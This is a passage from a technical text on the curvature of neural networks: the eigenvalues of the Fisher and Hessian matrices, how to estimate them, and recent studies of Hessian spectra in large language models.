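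In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) extended the question to language models. They trained a transformer with 150 million parameters on 3 billion tokens with Adam, using batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences. From saved checkpoints, they varied the learning rate and batch size together to see which combinations made a linearised copy of the model diverge. Large-batch training ran close to the deterministic threshold, while training with small and medium batches ran close to a limit set by noise. Cai and colleagues had found, in models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, that training well below a critical batch size was not at the edge of stability. They varied only the learning rate, so their test could not detect a limit set by noise.

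In the same experiments, Meterez and colleagues measured how long a model's gradients remain valid. They froze the gradients at a checkpoint, trained the resulting linear model, and compared its drop in loss with the original model's. The table gives the share of the full training run over which the two drops agreed to within 10 per cent, with a batch size of 64. The test stopped at 10 per cent of the run.

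| Training completed at the checkpoint | Gradients stay valid for |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0% of the run |
| 50% | 1.0% |
| 70% | 3.5% |
| 80% | 7.1% |
| 90% | 10.0% |

The $F$ of the initial weights thus applies to very little of this model's training. An $F$ measured late in training applies for much longer, which is a good reason to measure $F$ at a checkpoint instead of calculating it from the initial variances.

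### Outliers that come from classes

The theory's most successful prediction for trained networks seems to be the number of outlier eigenvalues. For random networks, it predicts one outlier per output with squared loss, or one fewer in total with a softmax. In 2018 and 2019, Papyan, and separately Ghorbani and colleagues, measured the Hessians of trained image classifiers and found most eigenvalues near zero and about as many outliers as classes.

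These outliers have different causes, though. In a random network with independent inputs, each outlier comes from an output's mean gradient over all inputs and does not depend on the labels. Training makes the gradients of inputs in the same class more alike, which creates other outliers. Suppose the 100 inputs in the running example fall into two classes of 50, and training changes the inner product of two gradients from 686 for every pair to 1,200 within a class and 200 between classes.

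| Eigenvalue of $F$ | Random network | With two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 709 | 718 |
| Second | 23 | 518 |
| Each of the other 98 | 23 | 18 |

The largest eigenvalue hardly changes, but a second outlier appears even though the network has only one output. This outlier's eigenvector is the difference between the two classes' mean gradients, so a step along it pushes the classes' outputs apart.

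In a classifier with $C$ outputs and $C$ classes, both causes can produce about $C$ outliers, so counting the outliers isn't enough to distinguish them. Subtracting the mean output does distinguish them, since it removes the outlier at 718 but leaves the one at 518. The eigenvectors of the dual matrix also differ. Their entries have the same sign for all inputs in one case and vary by class in the other.

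### Near-zero eigenvalues and redundant parameters

Some of the flatness must survive training because it exists for any weights. The Fisher matrix always has at most $CT$ non-zero eigenvalues, and rescaling always gives each hidden ReLU unit an exactly flat direction. It is harder to tell whether the other small eigenvalues mean that a network has parameters it could do without.

Couto, Mourão and colleagues (2025), in *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point*, studied this in networks with one hidden layer, one output and no biases. A random teacher network generates the targets, and the student has exactly the teacher's weights, so the fit is perfect and $H=F$. They averaged over unlimited Gaussian inputs, which means that no zero eigenvalue results from a shortage of data. For 10 inputs and 10 hidden units, the network has 110 weights, and their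 results give:

| Activation function | Non-zero eigenvalues | What the network can represent |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 | A linear function of 10 inputs |
| $z+\epsilon z^2$ | 65 | 10 linear and 55 quadratic coefficients |
| Error function | 110 | No finite list of polynomial coefficients |

For the first two functions, the number of non-zero eigenvalues equals the number of coefficients needed to describe the network's output, and the directions with zero eigenvalues are redundant. For the error function, the matrix had full rank in every numerical experiment, but most of its eigenvalues were close to zero and moved closer as the network grew. The number that stayed clearly above zero equaled the number of hidden units. A small eigenvalue therefore does not show that a parameter is redundant.

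These small eigenvalues matter late in training. Near a perfect fit, the loss eventually decays like $e^{-2\lambda_{\min}t}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue and $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. Couto and colleagues confirmed this decay in a linear network. Discarding the directions with small eigenvalues may cause no noticeable harm at first but still prevent the last part of the improvement. The student network in Couto and colleagues' study has the teacher's random weights, so the results do not show how many small eigenvalues a network has at the weights gradient descent finds on real data.

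### Estimating the trace

With one output and squared loss, the trace of $F$ is the average squared length of the output gradient. For a softmax output, use the log-likelihood gradient instead, with labels drawn from the model.

Ordinary training code returns only the gradient averaged over a batch. If the labels are sampled from the model, the batch size times the squared length of this gradient still equals the trace on average, because the sampling noise is independent across inputs. In the running example, a single estimate has a standard error of about 35 per cent, so reducing the error to 3.5 per cent requires averaging over 100 fresh sets of labels.

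Soen and Sun (2021), in *On the Variance of the Fisher Information for Deep Learning*, derived the sampling error in closed form. It depends on the fourth moment of the output distribution, and the variance falls in proportion to the number $N$ of labels drawn per input. For a Gaussian output, the relative standard error of one input's contribution is $\sqrt{2/N}$. For two classes it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-4g_1g_2}{N\,g_1g_2}} .$$

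The sampling error is zero when the classes are equally likely, but when the network is 99 per cent confident in its prediction, a single input needs about 9,700 sampled labels to bring the error down to 10 per cent. Nearly all of those labels agree with the prediction and give tiny gradients, so the rare labels that disagree contribute almost the whole total. Averaging over many inputs reduces the error. With few classes, it is better to compute the contribution of every label and weight it by the label's probability, which removes the sampling error.

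Using the observed labels instead can create a false trend. Suppose the running example has unrelated targets of variance 1. Its initial mean squared residual is about 3, so the observed-label matrix has a trace of about 9,000 instead of 3,000. When training reduces the mean squared residual to 0.01, this trace falls to about 30. This would look like a 300-fold drop in curvature, even if the network had stayed in the kernel regime and $F$ had not changed.

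### Estimating the largest eigenvalues

For the largest eigenvalue, start with a random vector $v$ and multiply it by $F$ repeatedly. Each product is an average,

$$Fv=\frac1T\sum_t\nabla_\theta f(t)\,\big(\nabla_\theta f(t)\cdot v\big),$$

so the computer never needs to store $F$. The running example typically needs only two multiplications, because its second eigenvalue is 30 times smaller than the first. With the class-related outliers at 718 and 518, it takes about five to get within 1 per cent. A trained network thus needs more iterations than a random one.

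*Taming Curvature* (2026) uses the same method for the Hessian. Earlier checks of the $2/\eta$ threshold covered only models with up to about 25 million parameters, partly because of the computing time. A version of the method that needs about a tenth of the iterations makes it possible to track models with billions of parameters.

Stochastic Lanczos quadrature estimates the whole spectrum. *WinQ* (2026) describes how the method starts from random vectors and uses repeated matrix products to build a small tridiagonal matrix, whose eigenvalues approximate those of the large one. A few steps approximate the extreme eigenvalues well, but the small eigenvalues need many more steps.

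### Spectra of language models

Meterez and colleagues used very long Lanczos runs to resolve eigenvalues over six orders of magnitude. The spectra of the Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix often split into a head of large eigenvalues and a power-law tail. The vocabulary size determined the size of the head, and most of the head came from the unembedding layer, which turns the final hidden vector into one score per token. The tail was the same at every batch size. These spectra differ greatly from the narrow bulk of a random network with independent inputs. Huang and Deng likewise note that trained networks have heavier-tailed bulks than the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts.

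The head resembles the predicted one outlier per output, but the theorem does not apply because this model has 8,192 outputs and a width of only 1,024. The softmax factor may explain why the large eigenvalues would spread out. In the unembedding layer, a rare token's eigenvalue should be roughly its average probability times the squared length of the mean hidden vector, and token frequencies differ enormously. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a smaller matrix, the Fisher metric for changes in the final hidden vector rather than in the weights. That matrix's spectrum follows the probability-weighted profile of the tokens.

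Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated Hessian spectra for models of up to about 120 billion parameters. They obtained each product from two gradients,

$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla\mathcal L(\theta+\varepsilon v)-\nabla\mathcal L(\theta-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon} .$$

The step $\varepsilon$ has to be chosen carefully. For Pythia-160M, a small open language model, clear outliers appeared for $\varepsilon$ between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$. At $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-2}$ they vanished, and the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. Someone who tried only $10^{-5}$ or only $10^{-2}$ would wrongly conclude that the model had no outliers. By contrast, using 30 times as many examples barely changed the spectrum.

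For OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model, ten Lanczos steps gave very large negative eigenvalues. Granziol and Juarev take these as a sign that the model has not memorised the test text. These eigenvalues must come from the residual term or from numerical error, so they don't contradict the predictions for $F$.

Granziol and Juarev also compared full Hessian products with products that kept only the block for each transformer layer. In Qwen-0.6B, which has 28 of these blocks, the relative error was 0.94 and the cosine similarity was 0.31. If all the Hessian's blocks, including those between layers, were equally large and unrelated, these numbers would be about 0.98 and 0.19, so the blocks between layers are clearly not small. This agrees with the random-network calculation. In a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model, the relative error was 1.21 and the average cosine similarity was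 nearly zero. They attribute this to strong coupling between layers. But for a random test vector, the product with a layer's own block is part of the full product, so even strong coupling should leave some positive similarity. Numerical noise is a more likely explanation.
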